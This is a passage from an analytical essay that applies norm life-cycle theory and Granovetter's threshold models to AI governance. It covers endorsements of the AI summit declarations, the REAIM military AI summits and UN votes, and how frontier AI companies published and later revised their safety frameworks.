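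Ratification took much longer. This is the step by which a state agrees to be bound, and it often needs a vote in parliament. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ottawa Convention Entry into Force* (1999), the treaty took effect on March 1, 1999, in the sixth month after Burkina Faso became the 40th state to ratify. By that date, 134 states had signed and 65 had ratified.

The mistake is probably a wrong word, and it doesn't affect the main point, since support for the ban did double in about seven months. But it shows that the date when a third of states had adopted the norm depends on what "adopt" means. The UN had 185 members at the time, so a third was 62. If expressing support counts, the norm reached a third at about the time Finnemore and Sikkink say it tipped. If only ratification counts, it reached a third around the beginning of 1999, long after the rush of signatures had ended.

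They add in a footnote that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful proxy for critical mass, because treaties specify how many states must ratify first. The land mine treaty required 40, little more than a fifth of UN members, and the 40th ratification came about nine months after the cascade it was supposed to precede. Women's suffrage is a much clearer case, because a state adopted the norm when it let women vote.

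States can also leave after a cascade. The treaty had 162 members by August 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty*, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Pakistan. The Dutch government's official treaty record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, shows that Ukraine suspended the treaty in July 2025 and that Poland's withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Both countries border Russia. A ban can gain more than 160 members without a major military power, but that power's neighbors may later leave. The two cases are rather good evidence that critical states matter, perhaps better than any Finnemore and Sikkink had in 1998.

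### How tipping works in a threshold model

Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has explained why norms tip. Sociologists have had at least a model of the mechanism since 1978, when Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* studied decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them. His running example is a riot, which is safer to join when the crowd is large because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the group that must have joined before that person will. An instigator has a threshold of zero.

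Let *r* be the share of the group that has joined so far, and let *F*(*r*) be the share whose threshold is at or below *r*. These are exactly the people who are willing to take part once a share *r* is taking part, so the share at the next step is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The riot grows as long as *F*(*r*) is larger than *r*. It stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone who hasn't joined is waiting for a bigger crowd.

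Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, are rioting. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would follow because everybody else would be waiting for at least two rioters. This small change in one person's threshold reduces the riot from 100 people to 1.

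A newspaper would describe the crowd in the first square as radicals and the crowd in the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost the same. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

More ordinary distributions of thresholds behave similarly. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the process stops at about four people, but if it is 13, nearly everyone joins. The outcomes differ, despite the same average, because the wider spread includes a few more people with thresholds low enough to join at the start.

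The same arithmetic applies to governments. Suppose that 30 of the UN's 193 members would require companies to test AI models whatever anyone else did, that another 35 would follow once 30 had, and that the remaining 128 would each wait until 80 had. The count would rise from 30 to 65, just over a third, and stop there. If 15 of the waiting governments were willing to move at 65, the count would reach 80 and then 193. In this model, the count keeps rising only if some governments are ready to move at the number already reached, whether or not that number is a third. A campaigner with 65 supporters should therefore approach the few governments that are almost persuaded before the most stubborn ones.

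Real norms are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that everyone in Granovetter's model obeys their threshold exactly. They ran simulations in which people close to their threshold sometimes joined early or held back, and could later drop out. A small amount of this randomness made the final outcome more predictable, because someone who joined early could fill a gap between thresholds that would otherwise have stopped the process. Randomness could even start the process when there was no instigator. Governments are surely at least this erratic. A minister may sign a text because the host is an important trading partner, or fail to sign because there is an election at home. One missing government should therefore seldom stop a norm.

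There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying the model to AI. First, Granovetter takes preferences as given, whereas norm entrepreneurs try to change them, which in his terms means lowering thresholds. Second, the model describes repeated chances to make the same yes-or-no decision, but governments faced a different text at each AI summit. A government may have a low threshold for praising inclusive AI and a very high one for regulating its own companies.

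### Who endorsed the summit texts

The table covers five texts from the four main summits, as Seoul produced separate texts for leaders and ministers. They concern civilian AI only, as the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) explains in a footnote, and support for the texts on military AI is a separate matter.

The official lists for Bletchley and Seoul come from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The lists for Paris and New Delhi come from web pages of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), respectively. The counts include only UN member states, so they exclude the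 European Union, the African Union Commission, the Vatican and a UN agency for farm development.

| Text | UN members endorsing | Share of 193 | United States and China | Most demanding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 29 | 15.0% | Both | Developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 | 5.2% | United States only | Leaders support efforts to create or expand safety institutes and similar bodies |
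| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | 14.0% | United States only | Ministers plan to identify thresholds for severe risk and aim to develop proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 | 29.5% | China only | Participants reaffirm their commitment to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | 46.6% | Both | Participants recognize the importance of AI security and of voluntary measures by industry |

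Some of these numbers changed after the summits. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late. India announced 88 endorsements for New Delhi, and within days Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 entries, including two international organizations. For Paris, HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories, four more than the official lists. Even if all four were UN members, the number of UN members that signed would be 61, still short of 65.

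New Delhi is therefore the only text that passes the one-third mark. It is also one of only two that both the United States and China endorsed, so on paper it meets both of Finnemore and Sikkink's conditions.

### Did support grow as the content thinned?

The summit declarations became less substantive. The word "risk" appears almost twenty times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and nowhere in the New Delhi Declaration. "Voluntary" does not appear in the Bletchley Park or Seoul texts, but appears once in the Paris text and ten times in the New Delhi text. In New Delhi, governments mostly "take note of" projects such as a charter on access to AI, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising to act. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding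 commitments". None of the earlier texts was binding either, but some were more specific.

The Seoul ministers' plan on thresholds was probably the strongest commitment, because it set both a task and a deadline. The British government presented it as the summit's main result in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement, which came out when the proposals were due, does not mention thresholds. It commends the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there.

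The most demanding text had the support of 27 states, and the least demanding had the support of 90. Governments may have gained some of that support by removing content, but the signatures alone don't show this, because the hosts also changed the guest list. Britain invited a fairly small group to Bletchley Park, and the declaration lists the countries that attended, so a country's absence from the list doesn't mean it refused to sign. The Seoul leaders' text has the fewest names because it covers only those who took part in a small leaders' session.

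Following the same countries from text to text reduces this problem. Of the 29 states that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 26 endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, 23 the Paris statement and 27 the New Delhi Declaration. Support within this group fell between Seoul and Paris, while the content was getting thinner, and then mostly recovered. The whole increase from 29 to 90 came from 63 newcomers. They were never offered a stronger text, so we don't know how many would have accepted one.

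Thin content alone doesn't explain the British and American decisions either. Both countries had endorsed the more specific texts of 2023 and 2024, but The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that neither signed the Paris statement. The United States had changed government three weeks earlier, so its refusal may reflect a new policy more than the statement's wording. A British spokesperson complained that the statement had too little practical content on global governance, which would make thin content a reason not to sign. But Britain then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has even less, so its stated reason for not signing in Paris looks rather weak.

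The newcomers might also have had good reasons to sign. Many have no frontier AI company, and a declaration about access to computing power, skills and research facilities deals with problems they face now. From their point of view, the content shifted towards subjects they cared about between Bletchley Park and New Delhi rather than losing substance, although the promises on those subjects were weak too.

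Endorsements of the AI summit statements do not measure support for any one norm, because the statements' subject changed between summits. Only 19 states, about a tenth of the UN's members, endorsed all four of the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration, and even they did not endorse the same standard each time. The 19 do not include the United States, China or Britain, which started the summit series.

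### Counting adoption instead of signatures

A government signs a declaration once, usually at a meeting whose host wants many signatories. Adopting a norm means accepting that some conduct is right for a given kind of actor and that departures from it deserve criticism. A signature can be evidence of that. It also gives critics a sentence to quote when the government falls short, and the government may then have to explain itself. But the sentence must be specific enough for anyone to tell whether the government has complied. A government is unlikely to have to explain, for example, why it failed to take note of a voluntary platform.

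A count of states that have adopted an AI norm should not require perfect compliance, since a state may accept a norm and still break it. But in the suffrage study, adoption meant a change in the law, and a useful count for AI would require similar evidence, such as a statute, a budget or a new public body.

A test for a tipping point should also track the same norm from year to year. One candidate is the norm that a responsible government has an institute able to test advanced AI models. At least twelve such bodies exist. One is the EU's AI Office, and the other eleven belong to individual states, which make up about 6 percent of UN members. If the AI Office counts as an institute for every EU country, the total rises to 37 states, or 19 percent. Both figures are well below the one-third threshold. The norm does better on critical states, because the United States and China both have such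 a body, and maintaining one takes money and staff rather than a signature. The norm therefore appears to be still emerging. That is not unusually slow after three years, since women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty states.

A good measure would then include the later adopters' motives, since a cascade means adoption without pressure at home. Kenya joined the network of institutes without having a frontier company to test, possibly because it wanted to belong to a respected group of states, get technical help, or have a say in how others test the models that Kenyans use. Interviews with the officials involved would distinguish these motives much better than a list of members can. It would also help to record what governments say when another government closes its institute or cuts the institute's budget. If nobody objects, having an institute is a common practice but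 not yet a norm.

Counting the states that have adopted a norm works less well when the norm applies to companies. If every country without a frontier developer required tests before release, far more than 65 states would have adopted the norm, but a developer could avoid the requirement by not selling in those countries. Weighting each country by its share of AI development would address this problem, but a few governments would then decide the result.

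At the Swiss summit in June 2027, the hosts could test support for the Seoul ministers' sentence on thresholds for severe risk by putting it, unchanged, to everyone who attends. If many of the states that signed in New Delhi accepted it, support for that standard would have grown. If the United States refused the sentence, which it endorsed in 2024, that would also be informative.

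## How norms spread and lose support: the case of military AI

Norms on military AI have lost support at a series of international summits but kept it at the United Nations. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in 2023. More than 50 states endorsed the first summit's text and more than 60 the second, but only 45 have endorsed the third. At the United Nations, more than 160 states voted for resolutions on military AI that the same two countries sponsored. Explaining this pattern requires understanding why governments follow norms they did not ask for and how norms lose support. Finnemore and Sikkink mostly left the second question to later scholars.

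### Why governments follow norms they did not seek

Socialization works through a government's idea of what kind of state it leads. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that once enough states have adopted a norm, following it becomes part of being a proper state, or a proper member of a narrower group such as European democracies. A government that resists the norm then has to defend its standing as well as its policy.

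Governments respond to this pressure for the sake of legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Legitimacy matters at home because people judge their government partly by comparing it with others, and a government they think illegitimate has to rely more on force, which is expensive. A government that conforms doesn't have to explain itself to its peers. Leaders want the esteem of others, and they also want to think well of themselves.

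These pressures affect some governments more than others. Foreign criticism does little to support a norm in a country whose citizens resent the criticism or never hear it, and a leader may care about the US government's opinion but not about that of UN forums in Geneva.

Concern for image can influence great powers too. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston argues that it helped persuade China to sign the nuclear test ban in 1996, although China had tested far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia and so had more to lose by stopping. Margarita Petrova makes a similar argument about Britain and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Campaigners held Britain to its own claims of humanitarian leadership and offered it praise for changing course, and in May 2008 it agreed to give up weapons that its armed forces had wanted to keep. Image was probably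 not the only reason in either case. China, for example, finished a series of tests just before it signed.

### Four ways a norm can change or fail

Antje Wiener, the main theorist of contestation, holds that people dispute norms all the time, because officials from different backgrounds read the same words differently. She does not consider this a failure, since those who have to live under a norm are more likely to accept it if they have had a chance to object to it and change it. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann add that arguing over whether a norm covers a particular case can clarify and strengthen it, while arguing over whether it is valid at all tends to weaken it.

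The distinction between disputing a norm's scope and rejecting the norm can be hard to apply. China has said that it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. But in a 2018 paper it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would prohibit almost nothing. China formally disputes only the norm's scope, but the effect is close to rejecting it.

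Alan Bloomfield calls those who organize to defend the status quo against a new norm "antipreneurs". They have an easier job than norm entrepreneurs, who must persuade many governments to act, because antipreneurs only have to prevent a decision. In a forum that works by consensus, one determined government can do that by asking for more study.

Amitav Acharya studied how local officials adapt foreign norms to fit what their region already believes. In the 1990s the Association of Southeast Asian Nations accepted the idea of discussing security with outside powers after reshaping it to suit the region's habit of informal consultation. It rejected a Thai proposal that members comment more openly on one another's internal affairs, which clashed with its rule against interference. Adaptation can spread a norm where persuasion alone would fail, often by making the norm less demanding. It can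 also make a norm more demanding. Latin American and Caribbean states, whose region had banned nuclear weapons decades earlier, met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

Norms can also decay. According to Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, this happens when violations go unpunished and other states conclude that the rule no longer holds. In 1936, for example, the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety, but the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg declined to base the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rule, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way. A change in conduct that nobody criticizes any more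 is therefore much stronger evidence of decay than a drop in signatures.

### The REAIM summits

The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 text from The Hague, and the United States, but not China, endorsed the 2024 text from Seoul. Neither endorsed the February 2026 text from A Coruña, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Three weeks after that summit, RSIS counted 40 endorsements from the 85 states that had attended. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 states, or 23 percent of UN members. Support has therefore fallen slightly less than the first reports suggested, but the two strongest military powers are still not on the list.

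The remaining support is heavily European. Of the 45 states, 31 belong to the Council of Europe, four are African and three are Latin American. The organizers had tried to avoid this by holding regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago before the Seoul summit. All four host countries endorsed the 2026 text, as Acharya would expect, though the organizers presumably chose hosts that already supported the idea. Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, also endorsed it.

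RSIS attributes the lost momentum partly to a delay, since the summit was due in 2025, and to worse relations between the United States and both China and Europe. These causes explain the American absence better than the absence of so many smaller states. Some of those states may have been opposed or indifferent, but others may have wanted something stronger. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on Spain's list, yet in November 2026 they were among seven countries that proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

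The document is practical despite the fall in support. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) asks states to train operators before they use a system in the field, keep audit trails, review whether new weapons are legal and consider naming a senior official for responsible AI. It also says AI systems that advise commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Phrases such as "where feasible" and "consistent with national security" make much of the rest optional.

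The text is weakest on the most dangerous subject. The Dutch government had launched an expert commission at the 2023 summit, with the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies as its secretariat, as HCSS (2026) explains. The commission made five core recommendations in September 2025. The summit text took up two of them, on respecting law and ethics and on national policies that keep humans responsible. By RSIS's reading, it left out the other three:

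- a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to help countries build up their knowledge.

In the 2026 text, a paragraph on regional centers and lists of contacts is a weak substitute for the expert network, and nothing replaces the nuclear recommendation. The nonbinding Seoul text of 2024 had stressed the importance of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the 2026 text does not mention nuclear weapons. RSIS does not find these changes surprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals and most governments are wary of paying for new bodies. Still, a standard that appears in one summit's text and is missing from the next has lost support in that forum, whatever the reason.

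### The UN resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote.

| Text | Forum | Support | Position of the great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | More than 50 states | United States and China endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | More than 60 states | United States endorsed, China did not |
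| First resolution, 2024 (committee vote) | UN | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | United States for, Russia against |
| Second resolution, 2025 (final vote) | UN | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | United States and Russia against |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | 45 states | Neither the United States nor China endorsed |

Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution in committee in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, which is also one of the main principles of the REAIM texts.

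A year later the United States changed its vote to no. It said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). This is a dispute about validity, but the United States rejects international rulemaking, not necessarily responsible use, since it had launched its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI at the 2023 summit in The Hague.

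Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted with the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No NATO ally did, which is decent evidence that the norm has some influence on governments that usually care a great deal about American approval. However, the vote committed the allies to little, because the resolution mainly arranged three days of informal talks.

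Governments were more divided over a resolution that made a specific demand. On the same day, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. Britain, France and the United States voted no, although in 2022 they had jointly pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They accept the standard, at least in words, but don't want other states to impose it on them.

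The informal talks in Geneva in June 2026 were the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as the beginnings of a single, universal forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance and the number of competing initiatives will hinder it. The UN has since adopted the Dutch and Korean resolution for the third consecutive year, according to the Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

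The UN's disarmament research institute also founded a research center on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund it (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). Two of those powers, the United States and Russia, had voted against the 2025 resolution, so they seem to object less to studying military AI than to negotiating about it.

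### The autonomous weapons decision

Autonomous weapons are a separate and older subject at the UN, where governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. The Netherlands chaired its expert group and from 2024 drafted and revised a "rolling text" of possible rules. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This is better evidence of facilitation than hosting a summit, because other governments were willing to build on the Dutch draft.

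The members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with it. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). On November 21, the members agreed to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

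It is a small step forward. The experts' previous task was to formulate elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which is still undecided. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a more pessimistic view. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year.

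Bloomfield's theory explains this outcome well. Opponents of binding rules were heavily outnumbered, but they did not have to win the argument because any one of them could have blocked the agreement. The same balance of opinion produced a very different result in the General Assembly, where a resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6. That resolution was not binding, however, so being outvoted had little consequence for the United States and Russia.

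### Did the norm decay or move?

Some observers blame the UN process for drawing support away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the same two countries sponsored both and meant the UN resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. That was clearly their intention, but the resolutions could still have drawn support away, because a foreign ministry with few specialists may reasonably decide that it need not endorse a summit text when it can vote on the subject at the UN.

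The general principle that law and human responsibility apply to military AI has moved successfully to the UN, where far more states have voted for it than ever endorsed a REAIM text. The recommendations that the 2026 summit left out also have partial counterparts there. The General Assembly has demanded human control of nuclear command systems, though not in a treaty, and the new research center gives experts and officials a permanent place to meet.

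The UN resolutions do not include the practical guidance on training, audit trails and documentation that REAIM had begun to describe. Agreement on such practical steps is harder to carry from one forum to another than agreement on principles. RSIS reported no plans for a fourth REAIM summit when the third ended. If the summits stop, this work will be lost unless someone else takes it up.

None of this is decay in Panke and Petersohn's sense, because no government openly argues that machines should decide whom to kill. But diplomatic records contain very little about what armies do. If armies are quietly giving their weapons more autonomy and nobody objects, the norm could be decaying even while votes for it stay high. ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in war to a limited extent.

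### Can it spread without the great powers?

Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change what counts as acceptable even for states that never join it. The landmine treaty is the best evidence for this. The United States stayed outside it but used almost no antipersonnel mines for decades after 1991. Petrova's work on cluster munitions supports the same conclusion. The United States, Russia and China all rejected the ban on those weapons, yet the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, when the political climate had made it hard to get approval for sales abroad.

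Support for the landmine norm is still broad, although some of Russia's neighbors have turned away from the treaty. In December 2025 the General Assembly backed the treaty by 159 votes to 1, with Russia opposed. The far milder resolution on military AI drew five votes against. A norm on military AI could therefore succeed despite opposition from great powers, but features of the technology make the landmine norm's success hard to repeat.

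The biggest difference between landmines and military AI is visibility. A mine stays in the ground and causes injuries that a doctor can recognize. The wreckage of a drone may look the same whether a soldier or software chose the target, and an update can shift that choice from one to the other overnight. Campaigners can photograph the victims of an attack, but the pictures can't show that no human made the decision. Geiss makes a related point, that AI is entering so many intelligence and early-warning systems that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

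Weak verification by itself would matter less. The landmine treaty relies mostly on governments' own reports and on campaigners who check them, not on international inspectors. This works because outsiders can find mines and count the stockpiled ones that governments destroy. To check who chose a target, outsiders would need records that the attacking army controls. The audit trails in the REAIM text would create such records, but the text has no provision for sharing them with outsiders.

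AI's military value is another obstacle. By the 1990s many officers doubted that antipersonnel mines were worth the trouble they caused, whereas AI is becoming more useful. One side's defenses can also push the other toward autonomy. For example, jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator makes drones that can finish an attack alone much more attractive. A government that held back would put its soldiers at a disadvantage that might grow every year.

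Rules for military AI are also harder to define than rules for cluster bombs, which can be identified by whether they scatter smaller bombs. The REAIM text calls for human involvement that is "appropriate" to the context, the task and the operator's fatigue. That is sensible advice for an army, but it gives critics very little basis for judging whether the army has followed it.

A narrow rule would suffer less from these problems. If governments banned weapons designed to attack people without a human decision, for example, outsiders could look for violations in manufacturers' advertising and armies' purchases as well as on the battlefield. Supporters could also leave the consensus forum, as Canada did over mines in 1996 and Norway did over cluster munitions in 2007, after the same convention had failed to agree on a ban. The roughly 100 countries that want binding rules are more than enough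 to write a treaty. Such a treaty would not bind the armies furthest ahead in military AI, but Bower's evidence suggests it could still make their weapons harder to defend in public and perhaps harder to sell.

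## Frontier companies: from summit pledges to law and routine

The life cycle fits norms on military AI fairly well, since armies belong to states, but it fits norms on frontier models less well because companies own them. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states and expected campaigners to need government support. They note an exception in a footnote, citing the political scientist Paul Wapner's point that environmental activists sometimes pressure polluting companies directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's foam hamburger boxes.

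McDonald's began to replace the boxes with paper in 1990. The campaigners had advantages that AI campaigners lack, since every customer held one of the boxes and paper worked nearly as well. An AI company's customers can't see whether it tested a model properly, and holding a model back may cost the company a great deal.

### Two routes to a company

A government can apply an international norm to companies by turning it into law. The law binds even companies that disagree with it, but only if the government has authority over them or controls a market they want.

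The norm can also influence a company directly. The company makes a public promise, and journalists, campaigners, customers, investors and its own staff criticize it or cut ties if it breaks the promise. This pressure can build quickly and across borders, but it depends on people noticing the breach and caring about it more than about the company's products. Investors and customers may well prefer a fast release.

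The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an example of direct pressure. Twice a year the institute has outside experts grade leading AI companies on their safety practices. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition completed the institute's questionnaire. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said companies had shown little or no interest at first but the survey was now affecting their internal discussions. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, but companies that didn't care about their grades would have little reason to answer a critic's questionnaire.

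One norm has taken both routes. Under this norm, a responsible developer publishes a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what the developer will do when a model crosses one.

### The promise in Seoul

Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen organizations made the practice a joint promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined by February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts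 the later total at 20, including the chipmaker NVIDIA.

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy from an online archive of AI policy documents. The signatories promised to do the following:

- assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and give examples
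- explain how they would keep risks below the thresholds
- state what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or release the model at all
- publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and explain any later change of approach in public.

This is much more specific than anything the governments signed in Seoul. It has a deadline, and under its terms it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and can withhold details that are commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would increase risk.

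There was some reason to doubt that companies would comply. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had promised at Bletchley Park to give early access for testing had not yet done so.

### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, checked the 16 original signatories after the deadline. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). xAI did not fully meet the commitments. It had a draft in February 2025 but did not release a final version until August.

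By the end of the year, 12 companies had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are in neither group.

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scored zero on a criterion it did not mention, 50 percent for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm wording such as "we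 will".

The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The scores are low partly because the scale is so demanding. A company that copied the best available provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, which is a better guide to what is feasible. The average company could therefore improve a lot by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

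Some of the gaps concern central parts of the norm. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none had a real process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed. The study is limited because it covers what companies wrote, not what they did, and because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

In a broader assessment by the Future of Life Institute, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The table combines the SaferAI scores from 2025 with the institute's grades for frameworks.

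| Company | Framework published? | Score, 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No, although it signed in Seoul | None | D- |
| Alibaba | No, and it did not sign | None | D- |
| DeepSeek | No, and it did not sign | None | F |
| Mistral AI | No, although it signed in Seoul | None | F |

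The experts attributed Zhipu's and Alibaba's marks largely to China's regulatory environment. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns, so they may grade strictly. But the two rankings are similar despite very different methods.

The most important pattern in the table is that all five American-owned companies have published a framework, while the three Chinese companies and the French one have not. Well over half of the 20 signatories kept their promise to publish. That is far more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as the tipping point for a norm cascade among states, yet the norm has not cascaded to the leading Chinese developers.

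### How companies changed their frameworks

A published promise is worth less if the company can quietly rewrite it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, matching each commitment with its counterpart in the next version. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

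Let *M* be the number of material changes, *S* the number that the company's account did not mention even in general terms, and *P* the number that it mentioned only vaguely. Zhu calculates a strict and a lenient rate of silent revision:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Companies gave some account of eight of the revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 vague. The strict rate was therefore 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them.

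About three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the number and changed the baseline to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access, but the next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its list of changes.

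The three-quarters figure excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added. If those count as improvements, slightly under half of all the material changes weakened the frameworks.

Zhu relied heavily on AI models to classify the changes, and no other person coded them independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change clearly or only vaguely, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. Even by the lenient rate, companies left three in ten material changes out of their own accounts altogether.

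### From promise to law

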